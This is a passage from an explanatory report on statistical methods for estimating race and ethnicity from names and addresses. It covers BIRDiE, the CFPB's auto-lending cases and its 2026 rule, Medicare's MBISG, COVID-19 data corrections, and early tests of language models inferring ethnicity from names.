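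Suppose two surnames are equally common among the applicants in a neighbourhood. People with one surname are 80% Black and 20% White, and the lender approves 54% of them. People with the other are 20% Black and 80% White, and it approves 66%. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and White applicants, then:

- 0.8b + 0.2w = 54%
- 0.2b + 0.8w = 66%

The only solution is b = 50% and w = 70%, a gap of 20 points. Labels would give 12 points, the gap between the two surnames. Weighting would give 7.2 points, because it counts everyone partly in each group, which shrinks the 12-point gap again. This helps explain why weighting did worse than labels on party registration.

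Real data have thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Solving the equations directly can give impossible answers, such as an approval rate above 100%, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. One version estimates the rates in each area separately. Another combines information across areas, which helps where an area has few members of a group.

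BIRDiE also updates each person's race probabilities using the outcome. In the example, an applicant with the 80% Black surname has an 87% chance of being Black if the lender turned them down and a 74% chance if it approved them. Weighting by these updated probabilities gives the correct gap of 20 points. Ordinary weighting gets the gap wrong because it doesn't use the outcome when estimating race.

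For party registration in North Carolina, the two versions of BIRDiE estimated the Black–White gap at 47.9 and 48.5 points, compared with the true gap of 54.6. The better version's error was about 80% smaller than weighting's. Across all parties and races, BIRDiE's error was about a third of the error from labels and a quarter of the error from weighting. Most of the improvement was for Black and White voters. All the methods had fairly small errors for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. Using blocks instead of counties made little difference to any of the methods.

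McCartan and colleagues then used BIRDiE on federal tax records, which don't include race, so nobody can check the results against the filers' reported race. They found that Black and Hispanic filers were much less likely than White and Asian filers to claim the mortgage interest deduction, and that differences in home ownership alone couldn't explain this gap.

BIRDiE can also be useful outside the United States. Chasalow and colleagues combined it with their list-based version of BISG to estimate the share of voters in each Lebanese district's religious sects who were born in 1985 or later. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they used only the voter's locality.

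### When BIRDiE fails

BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. In the party example, White voters named Smith must be as likely to be Democrats as White voters named Thomas who live nearby. Chasalow and colleagues use the same assumption to prove attenuation. It is often more believable than the assumption behind weighting, that Black and White voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. Testing BIRDiE's assumption requires data on race.

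National origin is one likely problem. The Asian category includes people with Indian, Vietnamese and Korean surnames, and incomes can differ a lot between these groups. A difference between Indian and Vietnamese Americans could then appear in BIRDiE's estimates as a difference between racial groups. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and adding those groups to the model. If the estimate barely changes, the assumption is more credible.

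First names may cause more trouble than surnames, since parents choose them and the choice can reflect income and education. When Chasalow and colleagues used BIRDiE to estimate each racial group's Democratic share by county in Florida and North Carolina, adding first names to standard BISG reduced the typical error in five of eight cases. The exceptions were Black voters in both states and White voters in North Carolina. First names improve identification most for Black people, yet adding them didn't improve the estimates of Black voters' Democratic share.

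Lending audits usually compare applicants with similar credit, so they must also assume that credit scores are unrelated to surname among people of the same race in the same place. BIRDiE also depends on BISG's probabilities being right. If those probabilities are too high for Black mortgage applicants, as they were in the CFPB's test, the estimated gap can be wrong even if surnames have no effect on approval.

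The most serious problem for a discrimination audit is a decision-maker who reacts to names. Weighting allows for this but assumes that race has no other effect among people with the same name and address. BIRDiE drops that assumption and instead assumes that the name itself has no effect. A car dealer who sees both the customer's face and the name on the application could violate both assumptions, and then bounds on the gap may be the only safe option.

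## How have lending and insurance regulators used the estimates?

By autumn 2014, car lenders had agreed with the CFPB to pay about $136 million to minority borrowers. The lenders had not recorded borrowers' race, so the CFPB estimated it from names and addresses. Lenders disputed the estimates for years, and in 2026 the CFPB gave up the legal theory behind much of this work. State law still gives lenders a reason to make such estimates, and some state insurance regulators now accept them too.

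### How dealers mark up a loan

About 80% of US car loans are indirect, meaning the dealer arranges the loan with a bank or finance company, according to the Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023). The lender looks at the buyer's credit and quotes the dealer an interest rate, called the "buy rate". The dealer can add a markup and keep a share of the extra interest. Contracts between lenders and dealers typically cap the markup at 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

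Dealers don't have to tell customers about the markup, and many lenders discourage them from doing so. On a typical new-car loan in 2021, a markup of 2 percentage points cost the buyer more than $3,100 in interest, and the dealer got nearly $2,200 of that.

The usual justification for the markup is that it pays dealers for arranging the loan. The Chicago Fed found little evidence that markups depend on how much work the dealer does. Lenders often forbid or limit markups on subprime loans, which are often the hardest to arrange.

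### The Ally settlement

In March 2013 the CFPB issued a bulletin reminding these lenders that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applied to them. A lender that regularly takes part in credit decisions counts as a creditor under the act, even if the customer deals only with the car dealer, so the Bureau could hold the lender responsible for its policy of letting dealers choose the markup. Under a disparate-impact theory, which applies to policies that are neutral on their face, the Bureau didn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

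According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2014), its examiners compared lenders' approvals, buy rates and markups across racial groups, usually with regressions. For buy rates, they controlled for factors such as credit score, down payment and loan length. For markups, they generally left these out unless the lender showed a legitimate business need, because the buy rate already reflected the borrower's risk. If dealers charged higher markups to people with poor credit, and credit scores differed by race, leaving out the scores would make the racial gap in markups look larger.

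In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department required Ally, a large car lender, to pay $80 million for harm to about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers. That is about $340 each. Agreements with several other lenders provided another $56 million for up to 190,000 people, or about $295 each. Xin and colleagues report a series of related cases between 2014 and 2016.

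### From probabilities to payments

The total harm is the number of minority borrowers multiplied by their average overcharge. When race isn't recorded, regulators have to estimate both numbers using the proxy.

An overcount of minority borrowers doesn't necessarily make the estimated total overcharge too high. Suppose a lender overcharged 1,000 Black borrowers by $300 each, and BISG's probabilities are all 20% too high. The probabilities then add up to 1,200 Black borrowers. But among borrowers given a 60% chance of being Black, only 50% are, so the average overcharge in that group is $150. A regression that uses the probabilities directly treats that $150 as the effect of a 60% chance, which implies an overcharge of $150 / 0.6 = $250 for each Black borrower. The estimated total is 1,200 × $250 = $300,000, the same as the true total.

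The two errors cancel only if overcharging depends on race alone. If dealers in neighbourhoods with more Black residents charge everyone more, the regression counts some of the neighbourhood difference as a racial one, and the total comes out too high.

A lender can have a correct total and still not know which borrowers to pay. A borrower with a 60% chance of being Black counts as 0.6 of a Black borrower in the estimate, but the lender must either send that person a cheque or not. In the Bureau's mortgage test, even the 50% threshold missed 40% of Black applicants, and some of the people it selected weren't Black. Sending letters that ask borrowers to confirm their race would prevent most of the wrong payments, but it wouldn't help people who never got a letter, many of whom would be Black borrowers in mostly White neighbourhoods.

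Some lenders began compensating borrowers as often as monthly by adjusting their interest rates when a disparity appeared. Car lenders generally can't ask about race, so they presumably also used a proxy to choose which borrowers to compensate. This is riskier than using a proxy to measure a gap, because a borrower whom the proxy misses keeps paying the higher rate.

Limiting the markup avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing anyone's race. The CFPB said its experience suggested that a cap of 1 percentage point might reduce or even effectively eliminate the disparities. Some lenders tried paying dealers in ways that didn't depend on a discretionary markup. The National Automobile Dealers Association objected that an industry-wide move to flat fees would end the discounts that dealers give some buyers. This objection to flat fees is reasonable, but it is weaker against a cap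 because dealers could still charge less than the maximum.

### Did minority borrowers pay more?

The best evidence comes from a Chicago Fed economist who used BISG to analyse millions of loans made between 2008 and 2013. The average markup was higher than for White borrowers by 0.21 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.18 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.11 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. The most common markup was zero for White borrowers and 2 points, the usual maximum, for Black borrowers.

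According to the article, these gaps cost hundreds of dollars per loan, which seems too high for the loans in the study. A markup of 2 points added nearly $1,400 in interest to a typical loan in the data, so a gap of 0.21 points would add about $150. On the larger loans of 2021, the same gap would cost about $330.

Borrowers' credit, the type of car and the terms of the sale didn't explain the gaps. Poor bargaining probably didn't either, because Black and White customers paid almost the same price for the same model in the same area. According to the article, dealers' prejudice is the likely cause. The price comparison is especially useful because it covers the same customers negotiating with the same dealers, though it also relies on estimated race.

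The gaps varied a good deal by region. Black borrowers paid 0.40 points more than White borrowers in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, but 0.12 points less on the Pacific coast. Some of this variation may come from BISG, because its errors differ from state to state.

The article argues that BISG suits car loans because over 90% of households own a car and borrowing rates look similar across racial groups. This is a good answer to the complaint that BISG overcounted Black applicants in a test on mortgages, where Black people made up a much smaller share of applicants than of the population. The argument is less convincing for a single lender, whose customers may differ from the population as much as mortgage applicants do.

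### The fight over the method

The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders, commissioned the 2014 study by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane. They tested BISG on mortgage data, which includes race, and reported significant bias and high error rates, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. One main finding concerned people with at least an 80% chance of being Black under BISG.

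In the Bureau's own test, an 80% cutoff also missed most Black borrowers, as the critics had said. But the Bureau added up probabilities instead of using a cutoff, so the high error rates at 80% don't show that Ally paid too much.

A more damaging finding was that regressions with BISG race gave larger gaps than the same regressions with reported race. According to Xin and colleagues, a 2018 study by Zhang that also used mortgage data found the same. Zhang's agreement matters because the trade group had an obvious interest in the result.

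By contrast, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) found that gaps in loan approvals looked smaller with proxies than with race judged from images. In Voicu's mortgage regressions, whether the proxies shrank the gap depended on how they were included.

Images may be the better benchmark for car loans because the dealer sees the customer. A proxy can exaggerate or understate the gap, depending largely on whether prices differ between neighbours or mainly between places. The mortgage studies can't show which was true of Ally's loans.

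The Bureau knew about the risk before it settled with Ally. F&I and Showroom's *(UPDATED) CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015) summarises a September 2015 story in the trade newspaper American Banker, which was based on internal CFPB documents. In an April 2013 memo, an assistant director in the Bureau's fair-lending office accepted that there might be some risk of overestimating disparities, but argued that the alternative carried "an equal (and perhaps greater) risk of underestimating disparities" and therefore the harm to consumers.

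The Bureau's spokesperson replied that nothing in the story disputed that discrimination existed or that minority borrowers had paid more. This was true, but it didn't address the complaint that the method could make penalties too large. The memo is a better defence. When errors can go either way, choosing the method that gives the lowest penalty also harms borrowers. Still, a lender facing an $80 million bill could reasonably ask for a range instead of a single figure.

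In July 2015 a House committee voted 47 to 10 for a bill to repeal the 2013 bulletin and add steps to the Bureau's process for writing guidance. Congress later disapproved the bulletin through a joint resolution, which the president signed in May 2018. The resolution left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B unchanged, so lenders could still face disparate-impact claims.

### How lenders test their own models

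The CFPB wrote in 2014 that many lenders used proxies too, and it encouraged lenders to check their own loans for disparities. The legal standard at the time also gave them a reason to compare ways of making decisions. A practice with unequal effects could be unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. For a machine-learned credit model, this meant looking for another model that predicted defaults about as well but produced a smaller racial gap.

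A proxy can lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Suppose a lender has two models that predict defaults equally well. Its applicants come from two neighbourhoods, a rich one with 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor one with 30 of group A and 70 of group B. The lender knows only where each applicant lives and the make-up of each neighbourhood.

- **The place model** approves 65% of applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 40% in the poor one, whatever their group.
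- **The credit-history model** approves 60% of As and 50% of Bs in both neighbourhoods.

The true gap between A and B is 10 points for both models. This table shows what the lender would measure, in percentage points:

| | True gap | Labels | Probability weighting | Regression on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place model | 10 | 25 | 10 | 62.5 |
| Credit-history model | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 10 |

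In the place model, the approval rate falls by 25 points as the chance of being in group B rises from 30% to 70%. The regression in the last column extends that line to the full range from 0% to 100%, which gives a fall of 62.5 points. For the credit-history model, the same calculation happens to give the right answer.

All three methods make the credit-history model look fairer than the other model, although both have the same gap. The lender would choose the credit-history model even if its true gap were 20 points. Adding surnames would reduce these errors but not remove them.

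A lender could compare models more reliably by using more than one method, but the models' rankings would still be uncertain if all the methods shared the same bias, as they do here. McCartan and colleagues suggest using all of the algorithm's inputs when estimating race. This would help in principle, but it requires data on how those inputs relate to race, which a car lender usually doesn't have.

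### The 2026 rule

The CFPB published its final rule on disparate impact in the Federal Register on April 22, 2026. Regulation B had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit decisions, but the new version states that the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the Bureau or its predecessors had taken this position. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

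The Bureau argues that the regulation has to match the wording of the act, and that this outweighs people's reliance on the old interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts lawsuit, disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that a Senate report from when Congress expanded the act supported the effects test. Congress has also amended the act many times since without limiting disparate-impact claims.

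Courts will ultimately decide whether the act allows disparate-impact claims. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, so a judge could still allow such a claim, but only by rejecting the Bureau's interpretation.

Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau will no longer use disparate-impact analysis under the act. The rule removes the main federal reason to estimate race for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. In a case like Ally's, the Bureau needed to show a neutral policy, a racial gap and the lack of a good enough justification, and it used BISG to estimate the gap. A case now needs evidence that the lender meant to treat people differently, and a gap in average prices is weak evidence of that.

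Estimates of race could still play a small part in cases about intent. Under examination procedures from 2009, examiners who lacked data on race could use a surrogate for race to compare how a lender treated similar applicants from different groups. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that a lender still can't deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. For example, it can't refuse loans in certain ZIP codes because Black people live there. But there may be fewer examinations to find such cases, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has deferred its fair-lending exams.

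Consumer Finance Monitor, a law blog that welcomed the rule, argues that the old approach discouraged the use of machine learning in lending and that lenders can now use advanced models with more confidence. The critics it cites worry that regulators will find it harder to spot unintended discrimination by those models. That worry seems right, because a model can produce a racial gap without anyone intending it, and the usual way to find the gap is to compare outcomes.

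The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the rule in federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the act, that the 32-day public comment period was too short, and that the Bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The group didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued, and the rule took effect on July 21.

### Housing law and the states

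Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and other loans secured by a home. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows such claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on them, but a repeal wouldn't overturn the Court's decision.

This does little to preserve the use of BISG, because most mortgage lenders already record applicants' race. The CFPB has rejected disparate-impact claims for the loans where regulators need a proxy, so federal law still allows the claims mainly where race is already recorded. Unsecured loans for home repairs may be an exception. NCLC says the Fair Housing Act covers loans to improve or maintain a home, but Regulation B requires lenders to ask about race only for loans to buy or refinance one.

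State law gives lenders a stronger reason to keep using proxies. New Jersey recently adopted regulations that expressly apply disparate impact to lending. Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois also have laws under which regulators may be able to bring disparate impact claims, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. New York's financial regulator sent lenders a letter reminding them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

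A car lender in New Jersey can be liable under state law for a racial gap that it can measure only with BISG or a similar method, because Regulation B still bars it from asking about race.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act around the start of October (McNamara, 2026, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*). The version the state senate considered in June required the state's financial regulator to examine state-supervised banks, credit unions and home lenders at least every four years for compliance with anti-discrimination laws, including rules on disparate impact.

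The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026) identified a problem with the legal basis of the bill's June version, which required lenders to correct disparate impacts under the Unruh Civil Rights Act. That act, the state's general anti-discrimination law, covers only intentional discrimination. The bill's author agreed to rely on the state's fair housing law instead. Bankers' groups objected that the new exams could duplicate existing ones and raise the cost of home loans.

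The bill's author also promised to limit it to mortgage lending. If the final law kept that limit, California's examiners will usually have recorded race data and will rarely need BISG, and the new exams will not cover car loans.

### Insurance

States regulate most insurance in the United States, so the CFPB's rule doesn't affect how they test for discrimination by insurers. These tests have become more important as insurers use more outside consumer data and predictive models to decide whom to cover and what to charge. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a group of state regulators, urged insurers to test such models for unfair discrimination.

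Colorado and New York have both considered using a proxy to estimate customers' race when insurers don't know it. Xin and colleagues cite Colorado's testing framework under SB21-169, a state law on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms, and New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. Colorado's framework was still a draft when their paper appeared in March 2026.

Regulators in several states would let insurers infer a customer's race or ethnicity with "accepted statistical methodologies". This would give insurers some flexibility, but even a widely accepted method like BISG can produce a wrong estimate of the gap between groups.

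The North Carolina car insurance data show how this could affect a pass-or-fail test. The adjusted gap between Black and White drivers was $1.74 a month with reported race and $2.27 with proxy race. If a regulator had set a limit of $2, the insurer would have passed with reported race and failed with proxy race. With other prices, using the proxy could instead lead an insurer to pass a test it should have failed.

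Xin and colleagues therefore warn regulators not to treat proxy race as a simple replacement for reported race. Regulators could treat a proxy result near the limit as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of discrimination. They could then ask a sample of policyholders to report their race and check whether the gap is real. This would cost more than running BISG on a customer list, but it would reduce the risk of penalising an insurer for an error in the proxy.

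## How are the estimates used in health research and by health plans?

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities, uses a version of BISG to compare the care that different racial groups receive. It already has a race on file for almost everyone it covers, but these records are often wrong for Hispanic, Asian and American Indian people, so Medicare combines them with names and addresses. Private health plans usually have less data on their members' race.

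### Why the records are missing or wrong

People who apply for health insurance can often leave the race questions blank. Race is missing for 30% of people insured through the Affordable Care Act's Marketplaces and 19% of people on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, according to NHeLP's *Risks and Rewards of Demographic Data Collection* (2023). A private insurer may have even less data on race. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used 2018 to 2022 data from Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which had self-reported race for only 19% of members and imputed the rest.

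Medicare gets its race data from the Social Security Administration, which used to ask for it on applications for a Social Security card. Before 1980 the only choices were White, Black and Other, and the records of most people now on Medicare still use those categories. The agency then added categories for Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native people, but applicants could still choose only one. In 1989 it stopped routinely asking, because people had begun to get their Social Security numbers when their births were registered. A child born in 1990 won't turn 65 until 2055, so for now the old categories are probably a bigger problem than the missing answers.

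HHS OIG's *Inaccuracies in Medicare's Race and Ethnicity Data Hinder the Ability To Assess Health Disparities* (2022), a review by the health department's inspector general, reports that Social Security's records identify only 3% of people on Medicare as Hispanic, although about 8% of Americans over 65 are. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, therefore uses a simple algorithm to relabel people as Hispanic or Asian based on surname lists, residence in Puerto Rico or Hawaii, and requests for material in Spanish. This raises the recorded Hispanic share to 8.7%, so the algorithm supplies about two-thirds of the Hispanic labels in Medicare's records.

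HHS OIG checked the corrected records against the race reported for about 5 million people in nursing homes:

| Reported group | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 87% | 72% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 76% | 83% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 65% | 54% |

Without the algorithm, recall would have been about 32% for Hispanic people and 58% for Asian and Pacific Islander people. Precision may be better across Medicare as a whole, because the nursing-home group has a larger share of White and Black people, who can be mislabeled as members of the other groups. The benchmark also contains errors, because a caregiver or clinician sometimes answers for a resident.

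### How MBISG combines the evidence

Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) starts with BISG's six probabilities for each person and adds the race code in Medicare's records, the person's first name, and demographic and coverage details. It weights this evidence using a statistical model fitted to data from people on Medicare who reported their race in a survey.

Haas, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *Imputation of race/ethnicity to enable measurement of HEDIS performance by race/ethnicity*, developed version 2.0 using 284,627 people's answers to a 2014 survey about their care. They compared several models by the correlation between estimated and self-reported race, using cross-validation, which tests a model on people whose answers weren't used to fit it. The chosen model's correlations were between 0.88 and 0.95 for Hispanic, White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander people.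 It removed 25% to 39% of the previous version's error for three of those groups, but only 9% for Black people.

In the CFPB's mortgage test, plain BISG had a correlation of only 0.70 for Black applicants. MBISG's lowest correlation is 0.88, so although the populations differ, no other group can have gained more from the switch to MBISG. This is probably because Social Security's form always had a "Black" box, which makes Medicare's records most useful for the people whose surnames are least informative.

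CMS released the current version of MBISG, 2.1.2, in 2023. Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026), written for researchers who use CMS data, reports that this version has C-statistics (another name for AUC) of 0.99 for Black people and for Asian and Pacific Islander people, 0.97 for Hispanic people and for White people, and 0.84 for American Indian and Alaska Native people.

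The guide also reports that 90% of people have a probability above 0.90 for one group, and 98% have one above 0.70. These figures give a better indication of how many labels are right. If the probabilities are calibrated, assigning everyone to their most likely group would label at least 87% of them correctly, though the share could be much lower in small groups.

### Comparing care without labelling patients

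CMS calibrates the probabilities so that analysts can use probability weighting to compare groups' care without labelling any patient.

In the guide's diabetes example, the analyst weights everyone in traditional Medicare, the part the government runs directly, by their probability of being Black. The weights add up to 1,832,107 Black patients, of whom 678,137 had diabetes, or 37.0%. (The guide's text gives 36.08%, which doesn't match its counts.) Repeating this with the probabilities for the other groups gives a rate for each.

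Another option is multiple imputation. The analyst makes several copies of the data, randomly assigns each person to one group in each copy according to their probabilities, and combines the results. Someone with a 70% chance of being Hispanic would be labeled Hispanic in about seven copies out of ten. This gives a more realistic margin of error than using one label per person. Like weighting, it can still understate gaps between groups, because the random draws also don't use the outcome. This effect should be fairly small in Medicare, though, because most people's probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

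For clinical care, however, CMS's 2024 national report, produced by the research organisation RAND, labels each person with their most probable group instead of using weighting. The report covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that about half of people on Medicare choose. Its clinical data come from plans' records for HEDIS, a set of quality measures such as whether patients with diabetes get proper care. These records don't include self-reported race. The report describes MBISG as matching self-reported race with "85–99 percent concordance". These figures are C-statistics, but are easy to misread as the share of people labelled correctly.

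RAND compared each group with the national average on 41 clinical measures and counted a difference as meaningful only if it was statistically significant and larger than 3 percentage points. Black enrollees and American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees scored below average on many measures, including diabetes care. Asian and Pacific Islander enrollees scored above average on 13 measures and below average on 5, while Hispanic enrollees scored above average on 12 and below average on 11. White enrollees nearly always scored close to average, as expected for a group that makes up 69% of the total. Comparing every group with White enrollees instead would show somewhat larger gaps.

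The report flags a score based on 100 to 399 observations as imprecise and omits any score based on fewer than 100. For American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees, the minimum is 300, or 3,000 for measures where some plans report only a sample of patients. The report gives no clinical scores for multiracial people because MBISG is too inaccurate for them. With 400 observations, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in the sample, not errors in the race and ethnicity labels.

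### Filling the gaps in COVID-19 data

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, race was missing for 56% of confirmed infections in the United States. A group of researchers tried to correct for this in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes Atlanta. The county reported 19,637 cases between late February and mid-August 2020, and 7,145 of them (36%) had no race on record. The researchers worked in three steps:

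1. They ran BISG on every case, using surname and census block group. For 546 people whose addresses they couldn't place on a map, they used surname alone.
2. They compared the estimates with reported race in 12,222 cases where it was known. Precision was 93% for people labelled Black, 84% for Hispanic, 69% for Asian and 55% for White.
3. They used these results to correct the labels of the cases with no recorded race. Of every 100 such cases labelled White, they counted about 55 as White and divided the rest among the other groups. They repeated the correction 100,000 times with random variation, to show how uncertain the totals were.

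Nearly half of the people labelled White had reported a different race or ethnicity, whereas precision was at least 75% for all four main groups in Kaiser Permanente Georgia's test. One likely cause of the lower precision is that Black residents had a higher infection rate than White residents, so Black people made up a larger share of cases than would be expected from BISG's population tables. Without the third step, the study would have counted too many White cases and too few Black ones.

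The corrected infection rates were higher for every group, because they included the cases that the original rates had left out:

| | Rise in infection rate | Rise in gap with White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Hispanic | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Asian | 1.8-fold | not given |
| White | 1.7-fold | |

The researchers concluded that national figures based only on complete records may understate racial disparities. This holds for the absolute gaps, the differences in infections per 1,000 people, but much of the increase in those gaps comes from counting more cases. Adding back the missing 36% of cases would raise every rate and gap about 1.6-fold even if those cases had the same racial mix as the others. The Hispanic gap grew by about that much, and the Black gap by less. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate fell by about 12%.

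Measures of severity fell too. The share of Black patients who went to hospital dropped from 17% to 12%, and the share who died from 4.6% to 3.1%. Nearly all hospital patients and everyone who died already had a race on record, so the correction mostly added milder cases.

The method assumes that a label is right as often for people with no recorded race as for people with one. This rate, called precision, depends on the mix of people, and it changed over time in this study, probably because the virus was reaching different groups. If White people made up a larger share of the cases with no recorded race, as the results suggest, the correction moved too many of them into other groups.

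Among people enrolled through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* found the opposite pattern: those with no recorded race were disproportionately Black and Hispanic. Its method, a version of BISG that adds first names, assumes that people who skip the question resemble people who answer it and have the same name and neighbourhood. RAND, which developed the method, says about a third of applicants skip the question, so the results depend heavily on this assumption.

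### Small groups, individual patients and the incentive to ask

American Indian and Alaska Native people make up 0.6% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. If a method wrongly gave that label to 1% of everyone else, the false labels would outnumber the group's real members. To address this, CMS requires larger samples and advises against using the multiracial estimates at all. This keeps unreliable numbers out of reports, but poor care for multiracial patients won't show up in the clinical scores.

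A better algorithm may not help much, because people's own answers change. *Consistency in Self-Reported Race-and-Ethnicity Over Time*, by Haas, Martino and colleagues, compared the answers that people on Medicare gave in two surveys two years apart. The C-statistic between the two answers was 0.95 to 0.97 for the four largest groups, but 0.83 for American Indian and Alaska Native people and 0.72 for multiracial people. For a yes-or-no answer, this statistic is the average of recall and specificity. Specificity is close to 100% for groups this small, so 0.83 implies that only about two-thirds of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native in one survey did so in the other, and 0.72 implies that fewer than half of multiracial people were consistent. Some of MBISG's apparent errors are therefore changes in the self-reported answers used to check it. Haas and colleagues suggest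 estimating a separate yes or no for each race, which people answer more consistently.

Errors matter more when someone uses the estimate for one patient. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse guide calls MBISG "unsuitable" for statements about an individual's race. In its *Race and Ethnicity Stratification Resource Guide* (2026), the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), the non-profit that runs HEDIS, likewise rules out using imputed race to guide a member's care. Doctors have little reason to do so anyway, since they can ask the patient. But auditors don't have to check whether plans follow this advice.

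CMS itself predicts whether each person would prefer a survey in Spanish, based on their probability of being Hispanic and the share of people in their county who speak Spanish and have limited English. This use is hard to object to, because an error would at worst send someone a letter in the wrong language.

The estimates are harder to use for paying doctors. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts planned bonuses for physician groups that improve the equity of their care, measured partly with imputed race. *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care* reports an estimate from someone at one of these groups that the insurer's data disagreed with the group's own self-reported data for 20% to 30% of Hispanic patients and 49% of Black patients. These figures are preliminary and come from only one group. Still, a practice could improve care for its Black patients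 and see little change in its score if the insurer had misidentified which patients were Black. The insurer has also been collecting more self-reported data, which would address this problem.

Another concern is that imputation gives plans less reason to ask members their race. NCQA's rules do little to prevent this. NCQA prefers self-reported data, but it lets plans report any proportion of imputed data and doesn't require anyone to check that their methods are accurate. It also counts Medicare's enrolment records as directly collected, although it acknowledges that they include imputed data. A plan could therefore report the ethnicity of many Hispanic members as "direct" when the label came from Medicare's algorithm.

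The argument for imputing is that plans often don't have self-reported data yet, and gaps in care would go unmeasured until they do. NCQA says collecting the data is slow because some members distrust the question, staff are uncomfortable asking it, and computer systems can't always store the answer. Self-reported data is also needed to train and check imputation methods like MBISG. NCQA may eventually require a minimum share of directly collected data, which would address the incentive problem better than banning estimates.

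HHS OIG recommended that CMS collect race directly from people on Medicare and then reconsider whether it still needs imputation. CMS accepted OIG's three other recommendations but didn't explicitly accept this one. Instead, it cited a budget proposal for Social Security to collect and share more data, and a possible pilot that would add questions about race to some enrolment forms.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

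Medicare appears to have stopped publishing its yearly comparison by race. CMS's *Stratified Reporting* page lists a report for every year from 2015 to 2024, the last dated May 2024. As of May 2026, it listed none for 2025 or 2026. CMS hasn't withdrawn the underlying estimates. The user guide, revised in March 2026, still explains how approved researchers can get them, but the newest file it describes covers people enrolled in March 2024.

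NCQA has increased the number of HEDIS measures that plans must break down by race and ethnicity to 22 for 2026, according to its *Data, Measurement and Equity*, and to 24 for 2027. For 2025, NCQA planned to publish only combined results, without naming plans. Under its *Health Equity Accreditation/Plus Program Name and Status Changes* (2025), "Health Equity Accreditation" became "Health Outcomes Accreditation" in January 2026.

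The new rules also call for data that BISG can't estimate. Since 2026, plans have had to report Middle Eastern or North African members separately, but the surname table has no such category. NCQA wants race and Hispanic ethnicity reported separately, but BISG gives no race for Hispanic members. A plan that relies on BISG will have to report those data as unknown or find another source.

One legal reason for measuring these gaps has also weakened. In 2026 the health department issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers organisations receiving federal money (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). NCQA's reporting requirements don't depend on that rule, so for many health plans they are now the main reason to keep producing the estimates.

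## How well do language models infer race and ethnicity from names?

In tests with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, the best language models infer race from names more accurately than BISG. Most of their advantage is for Black and Asian voters, whom BISG often labels White. Their advantage is much smaller when compared with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and it can disappear in a mostly White population.

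### The test

In January, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared six models with standard BISG. In October, a second paper by Dasanaike extended the comparison to 35 models and a stronger version of BISG. The main samples in both papers have 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with 2,500 per state from each of the four groups.

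The October prompt describes the model as an expert in American onomastics, the study of names. It includes a voter's full name and county, and the model must answer with one word: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other. The model gets no examples and no training for the task, so it relies on what it learned from ordinary text, where names often appear near mentions of ethnicity or nationality.

The table shows the percentage of voters labelled correctly, with Florida first and North Carolina second. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-V4 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

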